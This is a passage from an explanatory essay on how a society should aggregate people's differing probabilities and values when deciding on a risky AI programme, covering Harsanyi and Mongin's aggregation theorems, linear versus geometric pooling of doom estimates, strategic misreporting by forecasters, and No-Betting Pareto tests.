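P₀ = v₁P₁ + … + vₙPₙ and U₀ = w₁U₁ + … + wₙUₙ,

where P₀ and U₀ are society's probability and utility, and the weights v₁ to vₙ add up to 1. (Adding a constant to U₀ makes no difference.) Society's beliefs and its values must both be linear combinations of its members'.

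The result about utility is unsurprising, since the condition is in effect Harsanyi's. The result about probability is stranger, because the condition applies only to events whose probabilities people agree on, yet it determines the form of society's beliefs about all the events they disagree on.

### How the proof works

First take an event E that every individual considers exactly as likely as not. Society must also give E a probability of one half. Suppose it gave E more than one half, and choose two outcomes x and y such that society prefers x to y. One act leads to x if E occurs and to y if it doesn't, and another does the reverse. Both acts are lotteries, and every individual is indifferent between them because each offers an even chance of x and y. But society would prefer the first, which violates the restricted Pareto condition. If society gave E less than one half, it would prefer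 the second, which also violates the condition.

The next step uses Lyapunov's theorem to extend this from even chances to all events. Each event has a list of the probabilities that society and each individual give it. The theorem implies that if two lists belong to events, every point on the straight line between them also belongs to some event.

Suppose Ana gives each of two events a probability of 1 per cent and Ben gives each 40 per cent, but society gives the first 10 per cent and the second 20 per cent. The probability that the first event does *not* happen is then 99 per cent for Ana, 60 per cent for Ben and 90 per cent for society. Averaging each of these figures with the same party's probability for the second event gives 50 per cent for Ana, 50 per cent for Ben and 55 per cent for society.

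| | Second event | First event not happening | Halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1% | 99% | 50% |
| Ben | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Society | 20% | 90% | 55% |

By Lyapunov's theorem, some event has the probabilities in the last column. But Ana and Ben each give that event probability 1/2 and society doesn't, which the first step ruled out. So if each individual considers two events equally likely, society must too.

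Society's probability is therefore a function of the individuals' probabilities alone. Because there are no gaps, the function is also linear, meaning that a list of individual probabilities halfway between two others gets a social probability halfway between theirs, and likewise for any other proportion. The function has no constant term because everyone gives an impossible event probability 0, and its weights add up to 1 because everyone gives a certain event probability 1.

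Lyapunov's theorem also lets us divide the states into events to which everyone assigns the same probabilities, and we can choose those probabilities freely, for example 39, 1 and 60 per cent. So any gamble that a roulette wheel could offer corresponds to some act. Society assigns these events the same probabilities as everyone else does, because its weights on individuals' beliefs add up to 1. These acts therefore give everyone the same lotteries at the same odds, and by Harsanyi's theorem society's utility is a linear combination of individuals' utilities.

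The converse has a shorter proof. If society's beliefs and values are both linear combinations of individuals' beliefs and values, society evaluates every lottery at the odds everyone agrees on. Society's gain from switching lotteries is then a weighted sum of the individuals' gains, so it is zero when each individual's gain is zero.

### How much the weights decide

The theorem's only restriction on the weights is that those on beliefs must add up to 1. One person can have all the weight, so the condition permits dictatorship. Society could also take its beliefs from Ana and its values from Ben. Weights can even be negative. If society gave Ana's utilities a weight of −1 and Ben's a weight of 0.4, success would be worth −2 + 2 = 0 and catastrophe 98 − 2 = 96, so society would prefer catastrophe. Gilboa and colleagues point out that extra conditions like those Harsanyi and Mongin used make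 every weight positive, which rules out both dictatorship and this preference. None of these conditions determines how large the weights should be.

They still find the result encouraging. If aggregation were impossible, a president who had won by a small majority might feel free to ignore everyone else. They argue that the impossibility theorems don't justify this, because the theorems rely on a principle that nobody has to accept.

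The restricted condition allows society either to accept or to refuse the gamble that Ana and Ben agree to take. But the averaging rule that follows from it determines which society does, once someone has chosen the weights. If v is the weight on Ana's beliefs, society's probability of catastrophe is 0.40 − 0.39v. If society adds the utilities as they stand, its threshold is still 6.4 per cent, so it accepts the gamble only if v is above about 0.86.

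That figure depends in turn on the utility weights. The next table shows how it changes if society counts Ben's utilities more heavily.

| Weight on Ben's utilities (Ana's = 1) | Society's threshold | Weight on Ana's beliefs needed to accept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4% | above 0.86 |
| 3 | 13.1% | above 0.69 |
| 10 | 26.0% | above 0.36 |
| 38 | 40.0% | above 0 |

An official could reach either verdict by choosing a suitable row and belief weight, and both choices would satisfy the theorem. But the theorem requires the official to keep the same beliefs from one decision to the next. For example, if the government used a probability of 20.5 per cent to reject the first programme, it would have to use the same figure for the rival one.

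It also applies only to a single moment. Dietrich's *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (2021) shows that combining both beliefs and values linearly does not ensure that society revises its views correctly on new evidence. He recommends combining beliefs geometrically instead.

### Scaling everyone from 0 to 1

Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, objects that a theory is incomplete if it leaves the weights open for every decision. When there are at least as many people as outcomes, their utilities can usually be combined to produce any social utility, so requiring a linear combination may rule out nothing. He therefore looks for a rule that covers every possible set of beliefs and values, and imposes axioms on how its results should change when people's preferences change.

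One axiom applies when society is indifferent between two options and one person is indifferent between all options. If she comes to prefer one of the two, society should prefer it too, provided that her new beliefs and society's previous ones give the same odds of every outcome under both options. This restriction excludes spurious agreement. A second axiom applies to any set of options that includes, for each option outside it, one that everyone considers equally good. If people change their minds only about the outside options, and the set still includes an equivalent for each of them, society's ranking within the set should stay the same.

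The remaining axioms are milder. They require that society is indifferent if everyone is, that nobody can impose her beliefs on it, that small changes in people's preferences don't cause abrupt changes in its ranking, and that it treats everyone alike.

Brandl proves that these axioms leave only one rule, apart from special cases in which everyone's utilities are the same or exactly opposed. Under this rule, society averages people's probabilities with equal weights, rescales each person's utilities so that her worst outcome is 0 and her best is 1, and adds up the rescaled utilities. The first axiom prevents a person's weights from depending on what other people want, the second prevents them from depending on her own preferences, and equal treatment makes everyone's weights the same. The proof requires at least three people and four outcomes, and it is not known whether the result holds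 for two people or three outcomes. The rule can still be applied to Ana and Ben, but the axioms may permit other rules for them.

| | Catastrophe | Refusal | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Society | 0 | 1.48 | 2 |

Going ahead is worth 2(1 − P), which exceeds 1.48 when P is below 26 per cent. This is the same threshold as when Ben's utilities counted ten times as heavily. The averaged doom estimate is 20.5 per cent, so the government accepts the programme it refused on the original scales.

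The rule doesn't preserve every preference Ana and Ben share, and by Mongin's theorem it couldn't, since it doesn't simply copy either person's preferences. On the new scale, the good outcome is worth 0.02 more than refusal to Ana and 0.5 more to Ben. The rival programme is therefore worth 0.205 × (0.02 + 0.5) ≈ 0.107 to society, while the technology with known odds is worth −0.002 + 0.19 = 0.188. Society picks the technology, although Ana and Ben both prefer the rival programme.

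The rescaling also depends on which outcomes are listed. Suppose somebody adds a fourth, a permanent tyranny that neither the programme nor refusal could bring about. Ana considers it exactly as bad as extinction, but Ben considers it far worse, at −95 on his original scale. His utilities now run from −95 to 5, so the government divides them by 100 instead of 10. Ana's stakes in the programme are again ten times his, and the threshold falls back to 6.4 per cent. The government therefore refuses, even though nobody has changed their mind about the danger of the programme or the value of anything it might lead to.

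Brandl considers equal ranges reasonable when the list contains the best and worst possible outcomes for everyone, but accepts that they lose their appeal when the list varies from one decision to another. He quotes Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens, who introduced the rule for choices with known odds, as saying that the list should be "limited only by feasibility and justice". For advanced AI, that would mean deciding whether outcomes such as permanent tyranny or thousand-year lives are feasible before determining how much weight Ben's fear of extinction gets relative to Ana's.

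No vote or threshold could reveal the relative size of people's stakes, and scaling settles it only by stipulation. If Ana's 100 and Ben's 10 were in arbitrary units, scaling loses nothing. If they measured a real difference, perhaps because Ana is young and Ben has little time left, scaling discards that difference, which lets the programme through. Brandl notes that the weights could instead reflect how much a decision affects each person, but calls choosing them "a non-trivial ethical challenge". The requirement of equal treatment that gives Ana's and Ben's values equal weight also gives their doom estimates equal weight, whether or not either of them knows anything about AI.

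## Choosing society's probability of catastrophe

Even with equal weights, a government has to decide what kind of average to take. The worried group and the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration finished with median estimates of 20 and 0.12 per cent. Suppose a government gives the two groups equal weight and will accept a risk of up to 5 per cent. It would refuse the programme if it used the ordinary average of the two estimates, which is about 10 per cent, but go ahead if it used the geometric mean of the odds, another widely used average, which gives about 1.7 per cent.

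### Two ways to average

*Linear pooling* is the weighted average used so far, P = w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ. With weights of one half, it gives (20 + 0.12)/2 = 10.06 per cent. *Geometric pooling* multiplies instead of adding. When there are only two states, it takes the weighted geometric mean of people's odds:

P/(1 − P) = [p₁/(1 − p₁)]^w₁ × … × [pₙ/(1 − pₙ)]^wₙ

The two groups' odds of catastrophe are 0.25 and about 0.0012. The square root of their product gives odds of 0.0173, or a probability of 1.7 per cent. The methods still differ when the groups have unequal weights. The government refuses once the worried group has more than about 25 per cent of the weight under linear pooling, or about 71 per cent under geometric pooling.

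If the government knew that one of the groups had exactly the right probability, but had no idea which, the laws of probability would give it the linear average. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends that average for someone who hears 1 per cent from one expert and 10 per cent from another and doesn't know whom to trust. The linear average is then 5.5 per cent and the geometric average is 3.2 per cent, again on either side of 5 per cent.

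Very low estimates have much more influence under geometric pooling than under linear pooling. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99 per cent, with Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. The linear average is about 50 per cent whether "effectively zero" means one in a million, one in a billion or exactly zero, but geometric pooling gives about 1 per cent, 0.03 per cent and zero respectively. Hardly anyone can tell by introspection whether they believe a risk is one in a million or one in a billion, so it is awkward for a decision to depend on the difference.

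Geometric pooling also depends on how finely the government divides the possibilities. The philosophers Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, point out that the rule needs a specified list of states. It takes the geometric mean of people's probabilities for each state, then scales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the government splits "no catastrophe" into two states, "AI transforms the world safely" and "AI fizzles out". The worried group gives these 79 and 1 per cent, and the sceptics give them 1 and 98.88. Neither group's estimate of catastrophe has changed, but the pooled one rises from 1.7 to 7.6 per cent, and the government now refuses. The rule can even change a probability that both groups agree on. If both put catastrophe at 10 per cent but disagreed this sharply about the other two states, the pooled figure would be about 35 per cent.

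Linear pooling, which averages people's probabilities, avoids both problems. It gives an event the same probability however the government divides up the states, and if everyone assigns the event the same probability, the average equals that probability.

### Learning from new evidence

Geometric pooling has an important advantage in how it responds to evidence. Under Bayes' rule, someone who learns something new should multiply her odds of catastrophe by the evidence's *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the programme would end in catastrophe than if it wouldn't. If both groups see a test result with a likelihood ratio of 10, each should multiply its odds by 10.

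| | Before the test | After the test |
|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 20% | 71.4% |
| Sceptics | 0.12% | 1.2% |
| Linear average, taken again after the test | 10.1% | 36.3% |
| Linear average, updated by Bayes' rule | 10.1% | 52.8% |
| Geometric average, either way | 1.7% | 14.8% |

With geometric pooling, the government gets the same result whether it averages people's probabilities before or after updating on new evidence. If the evidence makes everyone's odds ten times as high, the geometric mean of those odds also becomes ten times as high. With linear pooling the order matters, which is why Dietrich recommends the geometric rule.

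In *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, Yang (2024) argues that the order should matter. Suppose Alice gives a 90 per cent chance to no disease outbreak and a 10 per cent chance to a mild one, while Bob is certain of a severe one. They then learn that there is an outbreak. Alice is now certain that it is mild, and Bob is still certain that it is severe. Someone who heard only these new opinions might give them equal weight, but someone who had also heard the old ones would trust Alice less, because she had given an outbreak only a 10 per cent chance. Updating the linear average of their original opinions makes this correction automatically, and gives a mild outbreak a probability of 0.05/0.55, or about 9 per cent.

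The same thing happens in the table. The worried group thought the alarming test result more likely than the sceptics did, so updating the linear average raises that group's weight from 50 to about 73 per cent.

Yang proposes a weaker requirement, that the order should make no difference when the experts had agreed beforehand on the probability of every state that the evidence rules out. The evidence then doesn't show which expert predicts better. Linear pooling satisfies this weaker requirement. Yang also proves that a rule must copy a single expert if it always satisfies the full requirement, follows the experts' unanimous advice, and assigns an option a higher value whenever they all do. Geometric pooling avoids this only because it can go against unanimous advice, as it did when two estimates of 10 per cent became 35 per cent.

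### When each person knows something different

Both rules can fail badly when people have private information. Mongin shows this with an urn of black and white balls, of which a few, say 5 per cent, are white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately, and put it back. An observer asks each of them how likely it is that the total number of white balls drawn is even (zero or two).

Someone who has drawn a black ball will answer 95 per cent, because the other ball is probably black too. Someone who has drawn a white ball will answer 5 per cent, because the number is even only if the other ball is white too. If both answer 5 per cent, any average of their answers is 5 per cent. But each would give that answer only after drawing a white ball, so both balls are white, and the observer should be certain that the number is even.

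The example refutes the principle that society should consider one event more likely than another whenever everybody does. Linear pooling always obeys that principle, so Mongin doubts that linear pooling is rational. He rejected the looser unanimity rule described earlier for the same reason, since he proves that it implies this principle if society maximises expected utility.

Estimates of AI risk can go wrong in the same way as those of the engineers who each knew of one flaw, though less dramatically. Suppose two researchers start from a shared estimate of 5 per cent, or odds of 1 to 19. Each then runs a different experiment and gets a result with a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises their odds to 3/19, a probability of 13.6 per cent. If the results are independent, somebody who knew about both would have odds of 9/19, or 32 per cent, but any average of the two researchers' estimates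 is still 13.6 per cent. If society's threshold were 20 per cent, averaging would lead it to accept a programme that it should refuse on the combined evidence.

An observer could get the right answer by multiplying the two researchers' odds and dividing by the odds they started from: (3/19 × 3/19)/(1/19) = 9/19. But the observer would need to know the starting odds and that the researchers' evidence was independent. If both had read about the same experiment, 13.6 per cent would be correct. Forecasters sometimes try to correct for private information by moving an average further from 50 per cent, but here that would lower the estimate when it should be raised.

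Pettigrew and Weisberg explain that geometric pooling can recover what people know if they start from the same beliefs and give probabilities for every detailed state of the world, including the evidence. In the urn example, the four states are the possible pairs of colours. Each person who drew a white ball has ruled out two of them. Two white balls is the only state that neither person has ruled out, so pooling gives it all the probability.

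Over broader hypotheses, geometric pooling recovers only half of the evidence. If one person sees 70 heads in 100 tosses of a coin and another sees 30 heads in a separate 100, pooling their views about the coin's bias has the same effect as seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses, though together they saw 100 in 200. Likewise, the two researchers' results together have a likelihood ratio of 9, but the pooled estimate reflects a ratio of only 3. Pettigrew and Weisberg add that anyone who reported a probability for every detailed state would already have revealed her evidence, so it is easier to ask her for it.

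If the two people who drew white balls tell each other their answers, each can work out what the other drew, and both become certain. Mongin conjectures that in harder cases no fixed number of such exchanges is always enough. He connects this with Aumann's theorem that two people who start from the same probabilities must agree if their current probabilities are common knowledge. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020), another version of Brandl's paper, also replies that the problem disappears if people can share their information and have a common interest in doing so. It adds that people may disagree for reasons other than having different information.

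That seems to be true of the worried group and the sceptics, since private information can't explain much of a gap that remained after eight weeks of argument. Private information could matter far more between companies that keep their safety tests secret, because each might have a worrying result the others don't know about.

### Leaving beliefs to the evidence

The restricted Pareto condition applies only where everybody agrees on the probabilities, but people may agree only because each of them lacks some relevant information. Mongin and Pivato call this *complementary ignorance*, and *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (Pivato and Tchouante, 2024) uses it to criticise the condition.

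To apply their example to an AI programme, suppose there are four theories of how the system will behave. The system is safe under the first three and causes a catastrophe under the fourth. Two citizens and an official each have private evidence.

| | Theories not ruled out | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| First citizen | First, fourth | 25% |
| Second citizen | Second, fourth | 25% |
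| Official | Third, fourth | 25% |

If both citizens would accept a risk above 25 per cent, both want to go ahead. Everyone agrees on the odds, so the version of the restricted condition that covers preferences as well as indifference requires society to go ahead too. But if any two of the three combined their evidence, only the fourth theory would remain, and they would know that the programme ends in catastrophe.

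Pivato and Tchouante point out that the official must learn the citizens' beliefs in detail to find out whether the condition applies, and that those beliefs reveal which theories each citizen has ruled out. She therefore already has the information she needs to reach the right answer, but the condition requires her to ignore it.

They trace the trouble to an attempt to solve two problems with one theorem. The first problem is what society should believe, which is a question about evidence, and the second is how it should weigh people's interests, which is a question of ethics. They therefore look for a unanimity condition that settles how to weigh people's interests and leaves open what society should believe.

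It relies on events whose probabilities people agree on almost regardless of their other beliefs. Two people may have very different expectations about the temperature in Paris at noon on a day ten years from now, but both will put the chance that the ninth decimal place of the reading is a 7 at about 1 in 10. They agree more and more closely about later decimal places. The mathematician Henri Poincaré used the same idea to explain why people can trust the odds of a roulette wheel without understanding its mechanics.

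Such digits can reproduce any lottery. For example, a gamble on two neighbouring digits a long way into the number could bring the good outcome if they are between 00 and 38, catastrophe if they are 39, and no change otherwise. This gamble has the same odds as the technology with known odds that Ana and Ben rejected. Pivato and Tchouante apply the Pareto principle only to gambles of this kind, as the digits move further and further along. Apart from technical conditions, they assume only that there is at least one pair of lotteries that everyone ranks the same way. They prove that society obeys this restricted principle if and only if its utility is a weighted sum of individuals' utilities, with no negative weights. The result places no restriction on society's beliefs.

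Complementary ignorance can't arise here, because learning about the weather or AI doesn't change a citizen's odds for the distant digits.

A separate condition in their paper does restrict beliefs. Under this condition, society should respect a unanimous preference between two options if both can lead only to the same two outcomes and everybody ranks those outcomes the same way. When everyone maximises expected utility, this makes society's probability a weighted average of individuals' probabilities. A government can adopt either condition without the other. The condition on beliefs is much less attractive when people have private information, because it amounts to the principle to which Mongin's urn is a counterexample.

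In Ana and Ben's case, the first condition allows the government to keep its threshold of 6.4 per cent. The government can then ask how each of them arrived at their estimate instead of averaging the two.

The *ex post* school of economists, which includes Peter Hammond, applies unanimity only to outcomes. It divided the problem in much the same way decades earlier. Mongin complained that the school never says where society's probability comes from. He grants that it recommends taking all the relevant information into account, but that may or may not include people's own beliefs. He also rejects the claim that the approach needs less information than its rivals. An observer of the urn who ignored people's preferences between bets would discard the evidence that settles the matter.

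Mongin is sympathetic to another criticism, that outcomes are never final. Even the successful outcome of an AI programme is a gamble, since a world with advanced AI could still suffer wars or abuses of power. People who rank success above refusal are partly relying on beliefs about these risks, and those beliefs may conflict as much as their doom estimates do.

The complaint about the missing probability also applies to Pivato and Tchouante, but it seems less damaging than Mongin suggests. The urn example shows that no formula can find the right probability from people's estimates alone, because it depends on how people arrived at those estimates. A theory therefore shouldn't supply such a formula, but somebody still has to choose a probability for the government to use.

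### Whose estimate should count

Society could give more weight to experts' estimates, but it isn't obvious who the experts are. AI researchers know how the systems work, but many know little about the arguments for catastrophe. People who work on AI safety know those arguments, but many chose the work because they already found them convincing. An official who decides which group is expert may therefore also be deciding which probability society uses.

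Track records look more objective. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists predicted threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results for the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers are now known. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall.

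Both groups underestimated progress in AI. Across four measures, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and the specialists 24.6 per cent. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had thought 2.3 per cent likely and the specialists 8.6 per cent. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the specialists by more. The specialists had expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

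These results give a government some reason to trust the specialists more about the speed of AI progress, and people who expect faster progress tend to give higher estimates of risk. But someone can be right about how quickly AI will improve and wrong about whether it will then kill people. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks, so track records don't yet give a reason to trust either the worried or the sceptical more.

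The participants' forecasts offer some support for pooling, because their median was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. The median still didn't beat a simple rule that extended current trends, and that rule can't be used for human extinction, which has no past trend to extend.

Giving everyone's estimate equal weight avoids having to pick the experts. The democratic case for equality doesn't justify equal weights, though, because it is about people's interests. Ben's life matters as much as Ana's whether or not he understands AI, but that doesn't make his estimate as good as hers. Equal weights can also count the same evidence many times. If nine members of a panel of ten base their estimates on the same article, that article gets nine tenths of the influence.

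### Exaggerated estimates

People who know that the government will average their estimates have a reason to misreport them. Suppose a government will stop an AI programme if the linear average of ten advisers' estimates of the risk of catastrophe exceeds 5 per cent. Nine put the risk at 1 per cent, and the tenth, Greta, puts it at 10. The average is 1.9 per cent, so the programme goes ahead. If Greta opposes the programme, she can stop it by reporting 50 per cent, which raises the average to 5.9.

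Geometric pooling would make this much harder, because Greta would have to put the probability of catastrophe above 99.999 per cent. But it would make understatement easier. If nine advisers said 10 per cent, a tenth who wanted the programme could get it approved by putting the risk at 1 in 20,000. Under linear pooling, even an answer of zero would leave the average at 9 per cent. Taking the median would limit the effect of a dishonest answer in both cases, though it would also ignore a lone honest adviser who knew something the others didn't.

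People may also exaggerate for reasons other than influencing a vote. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, suggest that in the AI safety community a high estimate has become a way to show commitment to the cause. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, notes more generally that forecasts attract attention and build reputations even when they prove wrong. People with money or careers invested in AI presumably have a motive to give low estimates.

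Paying forecasters for accuracy can't work for extinction, so the tournament used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for predicting one another's forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that, with so little evidence, forecasters will simply stay close to the published medians from earlier tournaments.

They also argue that ordinary scoring rules encourage high estimates. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so they say someone with a wide range of estimates should report the higher end. This argument is weaker than it looks because, as they acknowledge in a footnote, such rules reward reporting the mean of the range. The mean can be well above the middle of the range, but it is also the right figure to use in an expected-utility calculation.

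### Whether the numbers deserve any weight

Narayanan and Kapoor make the more basic objection that nobody's estimates are well enough founded to use in policy. Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from records of similar drivers, but nothing similar to human extinction by AI has ever happened. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with records of small impacts, but there is no comparable theory of AI. Estimates of AI risk therefore rest on personal judgement, which varies enormously. In the tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12 per cent or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25 per cent or less.

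They argue that track records could not solve this problem even in principle. Suppose one forecaster always reports the true probability and another does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. The second might overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. Being 95 per cent sure of telling them apart by their scores would take about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under another common rule.

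They also don't expect averaging forecasts to help, since forecasters may share the same biases. And they think governments owe citizens an explanation for restricting their freedom, which a guess can't provide.

According to *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, some people go further and hold that a valid probability requires past occurrences and a known mechanism, so giving AI doom any probability is a mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object in principle to probabilities for unique events, and they accept that better evidence could make estimates for AI doom useful.

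*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts, only vaguer ones, such as calling a risk "negligible". It cites Russia's invasion of Ukraine as a case where numerical forecasts did better than verbal ones. In December 2021 the site's users put the chance of an invasion before 2023 at 34 per cent. Their estimate rose to 45 per cent in late January and 70 per cent on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article saying that Russia would not invade. The invasion began on 24 February. This is a good example of forecasting under uncertainty, but wars have many precedents, so it doesn't answer the complaint that AI catastrophe has none.

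Forecasts of smaller disasters may help with that. Harford describes a new project in which AI systems forecast AI-caused disasters of various sizes, starting with the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds. Anyone can check those forecasts, which may reveal something about the larger risks. The systems put the chance that AI kills about a tenth of humanity by 2050 at less than 5 per cent. Harford still doubts that exchanging such numbers is a good way to start a conversation about regulating AI.

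Another reply is that a rough number can be enough. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that even a 1 per cent chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive would justify urgent research and precautions. Someone can accept this without knowing whether the chance is 1 per cent or 20. This is a good argument for research, because the money spent on it is small compared with the possible loss. It doesn't settle whether to stop a programme, because some people would stop one at a risk below 1 per cent and others only at a higher risk.

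Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. That is reasonable when a government wants to stop people from doing something harmless to others, but less clearly right for a programme that might kill Carol, who has refused the risk. A government that maximises expected utility also takes a position on the probability even if it declines to name one. It acts as though the risk is below 6.4 per cent if it launches Ana and Ben's programme, and at least 6.4 per cent if it refuses.

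They recommend that governments choose policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. A reader commenting below the essay asks whether the policies shouldn't also do good if the risk is high. Some policies may well pass both tests, but neither launching a programme nor refusing it can do so if the threshold is 5 per cent and the estimates run from 0.12 to 20 per cent.

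## Tests that need no single social probability

Sometimes a government can judge an agreement without choosing a probability. With equal weights, the two duellists' values for fighting add up to −4 whatever the first man's chance of winning, so the government doesn't need to know who is the better shot. Economists have built several tests on this idea. Some count an agreement if it would hold under at least one shared belief, while others count it only if it would hold under every belief people actually hold.

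### One belief that everyone could share

*No-Betting Pareto*, which Gilboa and colleagues proposed in 2014, is the most permissive of these tests. A person is *involved* in a choice between two options if, in at least one state, she cares which of them society picks. Option f No-Betting Pareto dominates option g if

1. everyone involved prefers f to g by their own beliefs, and
2. there is a single probability distribution at which everyone involved would still prefer f to g if they all adopted it.

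The second condition doesn't require anyone to hold the shared belief. The duel fails this condition because, at any shared belief, at least one man would back out. Ana and Ben's case passes because both would accept the AI programme at Ana's estimate of 1 per cent.

Gilboa and colleagues prove that the second condition is equivalent to one that doesn't mention probabilities. Each person involved gets a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and these are used to calculate a weighted sum of their gains from f over g in each state. A suitable shared belief exists if and only if, for every choice of weights, this sum is positive in at least one state. The duel fails this test because equal weights give (1 − 5)/2 = −2 whoever wins. Ana and Ben's case passes because both gain if there is no catastrophe, so every weighted sum is positive in that state.

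The first half of the proof starts from a shared belief under which everyone expects to gain. Any weighted sum of their gains is then positive on average, so it must be positive in at least one state. The second half uses a game in which an official names a state, a critic names a person, and the official wins whatever that person gains in that state. Both players may choose at random, so the critic's strategy is a set of weights on people and the official's is a set of probabilities for states. If the official has a winning reply to any weights the critic announces, the minimax theorem guarantees that one set of probabilities wins on average whichever person the critic names, and that set is the shared belief.

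An official can check the second condition knowing only people's utilities, which is useful because beliefs about extinction are hard to measure. Gilboa and colleagues also value the condition for being cautious, since a unanimous preference loses support only when no belief could justify it.

### Why this test misses disagreement about doom

That caution makes the test useless for the disagreement that separates Ana from Ben. Take any two-state gamble in which everyone gains if things go well and everyone loses in a catastrophe, and suppose that everyone accepts it. Each person's doom estimate pᵢ is then below her tolerance threshold tᵢ. Let m be the lowest doom estimate in the group. For every person,

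m ≤ pᵢ < tᵢ,

so everyone would accept the gamble at m. The agreement therefore passes, however far apart the estimates are. Nora and Felix pass for the same reason. So does Carol and Dan's agreement to refuse, because both would still refuse at the higher of their estimates, 60 per cent.

The test does reject agreements between people who want opposite outcomes. No shared belief would lead both the humanist and the successionist to back their programme, or both rival blocs to prefer a race to a treaty.

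Gilboa and colleagues designed the test for trades, which people can decline, not for decisions a country makes for everybody. They imagine a regulator who asks a pension fund and an investment bank to name one belief under which both would gain from a deal. If a regulator asked Ana and Ben the same thing, they could offer 1 per cent. Ben would not have to believe it, and the regulator would learn nothing about what happens to Ana if Ben is right.

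### An outcome that nobody expects

The result also depends on which states are on the list. Suppose somebody adds a state to the blocs' race in which AI brings such abundance that both sides gain 10, whoever gets there first. Neither bloc believes in it, so both give it a probability of zero and want the race exactly as much as before. But the race now passes. If the blocs shared a belief that gave 5 per cent to abundance, 5 per cent to catastrophe and 45 per cent to each side's victory, the race would be worth

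0.05 × 10 − 0.05 × 5 = 0.25

to each of them.

Gilboa and colleagues warn that anyone using their definition must choose the list of states carefully. They give the example of adding a state of "eternal bliss" that everybody considers impossible. This is a practical difficulty with AI, because a state of general abundance would look natural on an official's list.

One remedy would be to accept only shared beliefs that are weighted averages of the beliefs people hold. The average of zero and zero is always zero, so the race would fail again, while Ana and Ben would still pass. Gilboa and colleagues considered this restriction but rejected it. In one of their examples, Amy gains 1 from a swap in the first of three states and loses 1 in the third, while Bruce gains 1 in the second and loses 1 in the first. A shared belief supports the swap only if the second state is likelier than the first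 and the first is likelier than the third. Amy and Bruce both think the third state is at least as likely as the second, so no average of their beliefs supports the swap. But because their beliefs differ, at least one of them is wrong and perhaps both are, so the correct belief may not be an average of theirs.

That point is fair for Amy and Bruce, whose probabilities are all close together, but it is a poor reason to approve an arms race because of an outcome that neither side expects.

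### Splitting a decision into parts

AI development usually proceeds in stages, which creates another difficulty. Gayer and colleagues prove that two steps can each pass the No-Betting test but fail it together. Suppose that exactly one of two technical approaches, A and B, is sound. One company is 85 per cent sure that it is A, and another is 85 per cent sure that it is B. They consider a joint project with two stages.

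| | If A is sound | If B is sound | Value by the company's own belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage one, first company | +1.1 | −6 | 0.035 |
| Stage one, second company | +1 | −0.1 | 0.065 |
| Stage two, first company | −0.1 | +1 | 0.065 |
| Stage two, second company | −6 | +1.1 | 0.035 |
| Both stages, first company | +1 | −5 | 0.10 |
| Both stages, second company | −5 | +1 | 0.10 |

Both companies want each stage. Stage one passes because both gain if A is sound, and stage two passes because both gain if B is sound. But the last two rows are the same as the duel, so a regulator who approved the stages one at a time would have approved a combination she would have rejected as a whole. Gayer and colleagues show that approving steps one at a time can't produce a bet when every step only redistributes a fixed amount of money, but AI development can create or destroy a great deal of wealth.

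A test may also approve two projects separately but reject them when they are combined. Suppose two farmers who both expect a drought share the cost of a well, and two others who both expect rain share the cost of planting rice. Each project passes on its own because each pair agrees about the weather. A joint application from all four may fail because no single belief about the weather supports both projects.

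*Regulation based on differences in beliefs* shows how hard it is to avoid such inconsistencies. It sets three conditions for a regulator. She never objects to a trade between people with identical beliefs. If she accepts several unrelated trades of this kind separately, she also accepts them together. If she accepts two unrelated trades together, she also accepts each alone. Only a regulator who objects to nothing meets all three conditions. This is a strong argument against screening ordinary financial trades. It is weaker against screening an AI programme, because the programme cannot be divided into unrelated deals if a catastrophe would kill everyone.

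### The bet about the pillow

The *belief-neutral criterion* is more demanding, because an option has to be better at every reasonable belief and not just at one. Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, introduce it with a bet between two economists, Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson. Joe was 90 per cent sure that a pillow had a natural filling, and Bob was 90 per cent sure that it was artificial. They agreed that the loser would pay the winner $100. They could settle the matter only by cutting the pillow open, and the winner would then spend $50 on a new one. Each man expected to make

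0.9 × ($100 − $50) − 0.1 × $100 = $35,

so both wanted the bet. Yet together they were certain to lose $50 and a perfectly good pillow.

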